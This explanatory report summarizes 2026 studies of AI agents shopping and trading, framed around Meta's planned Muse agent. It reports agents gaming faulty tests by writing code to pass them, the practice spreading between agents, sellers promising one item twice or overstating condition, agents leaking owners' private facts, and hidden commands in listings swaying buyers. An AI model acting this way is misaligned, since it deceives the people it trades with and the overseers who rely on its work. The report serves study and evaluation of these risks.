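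Stronger models can still fall for less familiar tricks. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 bargained with itself over coffee beans 1,000 times, and every deal left both sides better off. But when buyers used arguments too odd to fool most people, some sellers agreed to sell at a loss. The researchers mention a similar weakness in GPT-5.4.

Honest marketing also affects agents. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measures each marketing cue by how much more an agent will pay for a product that carries it. If an agent were as willing to buy a coat labeled "bestseller" for $206 as the same coat without the label for $200, the label would be worth $6 to the shop. Agents responded to some cues and not others, in a different pattern from people. Shops would therefore have a reason to learn which cues sway agents and use them in their listings.

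Agents can also mislead each other without being told to. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents for 30 days. They then copied the market and, in each copy, had one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, take over 20 of the agents for another week. They instructed the agents to describe items truthfully and list only what they owned.

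All five models still tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, 71 times in total. Adding sales targets and deadlines raised the number to 107. A shop's stock system would normally prevent this by reserving the item, but in the simulated market the seller had to do that. The finding is therefore more relevant when Muse sells its owner's car than when it buys a coat from a retailer.

The researchers also told agents to exploit other traders. The share of these agents' agreed sales that went through with a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15% to 33%. It reached 55% for GPT-5.4 but rose only from 13% to 16% for GPT-5.5. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent. But when the researchers assumed that any buyer who inspected a bad item would refuse it, earnings rose only from $17.65 to $18.18. In a private sale arranged by agents, inspecting the item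 before paying would remove most of the reward for cheating.

### What agents give away

An agent can reveal roughly what its owner would pay without mentioning a budget. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for headphones in 720 trials. In half the trials, the agent received a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels a lot, and no budget. In the other half, it received only a budget, between $50 and $500, and an order to keep it secret. A second AI system then read the conversation with the seller and estimated the most the customer would pay.

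When the description suggested a customer who would pay $100 more, the estimate of what the customer would pay rose by about $100. When the agent had only a secret budget, the estimate rose by $21 for each extra $100. The estimates were almost as good after the researchers removed details such as the customer's job from the conversations, because the agent's questions still revealed what kind of customer it was buying for. Someone buying for a frequent traveller asks about different things than someone buying for a student.

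The estimates were rough, with an average error of $48. A shop with one public price can't use them to charge someone more, but it could use them to decide which coat to offer first. Muse knows far more about its owner than the short descriptions in this study contained, so its questions might reveal more. Muse could reveal less by asking every shop the same standard questions, but the results would suit its owner less well.

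*AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) is closer to the case of friends' agents making plans. It tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 Mini, in more than 300 invented situations. In one, two people's fitness agents have to plan workouts together without revealing that one person has a heart condition.

Without privacy instructions, the models revealed or hinted at 14% to 29% of the private facts when two people's agents dealt with each other. In group chats, the range was 16% to 30%. If four friends each had one secret with a 20% chance of coming out, at least one would come out 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴).

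Agents still leaked private information when given privacy instructions. Teaching them to describe a secret in vaguer terms led some to mention it when they would otherwise have stayed silent. The highest leak rates, 40% to 67%, occurred when several agents worked for the same person and passed information between areas such as health and social life. Muse keeps both kinds of information together, so it would have to separate them itself.

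*The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) found that models disclose more personal data when they believe the recipient is an AI agent rather than a human. In the planned network, most recipients would be agents. Muse may still disclose less than the models in these studies if Meta's training in discretion works.

### How cheating spreads

Agents that behave well alone may copy bad behaviour from others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models, and registered the plans in advance. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test. An agent could act honestly by reporting the fault or submitting correct code that failed the test, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which its instructions forbade.

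When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced the copying but didn't stop it. In an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Each network started with one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Among the rest, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

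All the agents in the networks followed the rule on their next problem, so the cheating didn't become permanent there. But in a separate experiment, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. Among agents that hadn't seen one accepted, 32% cheated.

These were all programming tasks, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Muse agents don't have a shared record of each other's work like the one in this study. In the planned network, an agent might instead copy a trick it saw another agent use to get scarce goods, such as renewing a shop's reservation again and again.

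Behavior differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Meta's agents would run on a small number of models, so if the main one resisted copying cheats, most of the network would too. If it didn't, millions of agents could show the same weakness at once.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) also found that testing agents one at a time isn't enough. In a working network of more than 100 agents acting for different people, security problems emerged that appeared only when the agents interacted. A few agents also began to behave in ways that limited the damage.

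### Which results newer models have overtaken

Some of the worst results come from models that few people would now choose for shopping. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its owner's budget in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for GPT-4.1.

| Finding | Models tested | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents often exceed the budget (Zhu and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 to o3 | Probably overtaken, since the better models rarely did it even then |
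| The side with the weaker model loses money (Zhu and colleagues; Anthropic) | GPT-3.5 to o3; Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | The gap probably remains, but the amounts are out of date |
| Fake reviews and hidden commands win customers (Bansal and colleagues) | GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Largely overtaken for familiar tricks, but not for unusual ones |
| The first offer usually wins (Bansal and colleagues) | GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A preference for what comes first was still strong in October 2026 |
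| Private facts leak between agents (Wang and Jiang) | Eight models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No newer result shows that it has gone away |
| Sellers promise one item twice (Wang and colleagues) | Five models, up to GPT-5.5 | Recent |
| Cheating spreads (Vaid) | GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Recent, but depends on the model |

A newer model can be less honest than an older one. In one of Vaid's experiments, a version of GPT-5.6 cheated in 44% of cases before seeing others cheat, compared with 9% for the much older GPT-4.1. Meta would therefore have to repeat such tests each time it gave Muse a new model.

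### What the simulations leave out

Real sellers often want customers to come back, but the agents in the Microsoft market didn't learn from earlier purchases. Suppose a shop usually makes $14 on a sale and overcharges someone by $20. If the customer finds out and takes three future purchases elsewhere, the shop loses $42 in profit, more than it gained by overcharging. The risk of losing repeat business would discourage many of the tricks in these studies, but only when customers notice them.

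Reputation may also help less than people expect. The agents in *BazaarBench* could rate and report each other, but new safety failures kept occurring in the last ten days of the month. A month may be too short for bad sellers to lose their customers. The Personal Agent Protocol could make reputation more useful by letting a shop recognise the agent it is dealing with.

The simulations also leave out legal consequences, so a seller that repeatedly sells things it doesn't own keeps the money. A person who did this could have to repay buyers or face prosecution. But real markets could also be worse than the simulations, because professional fraudsters would have far more to gain and could keep trying until something worked.

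Muse also asks its owner for approval before it buys anything, which agents in most of these experiments did not have to do. That check would probably have prevented the second snowboard and most purchases over budget. It would help much less if Muse ignored a cheaper offer, and not at all if Muse had already revealed a secret. Meta could make approval more useful by having Muse show the two best offers it turned down, so the owner could compare three prices in a few seconds.
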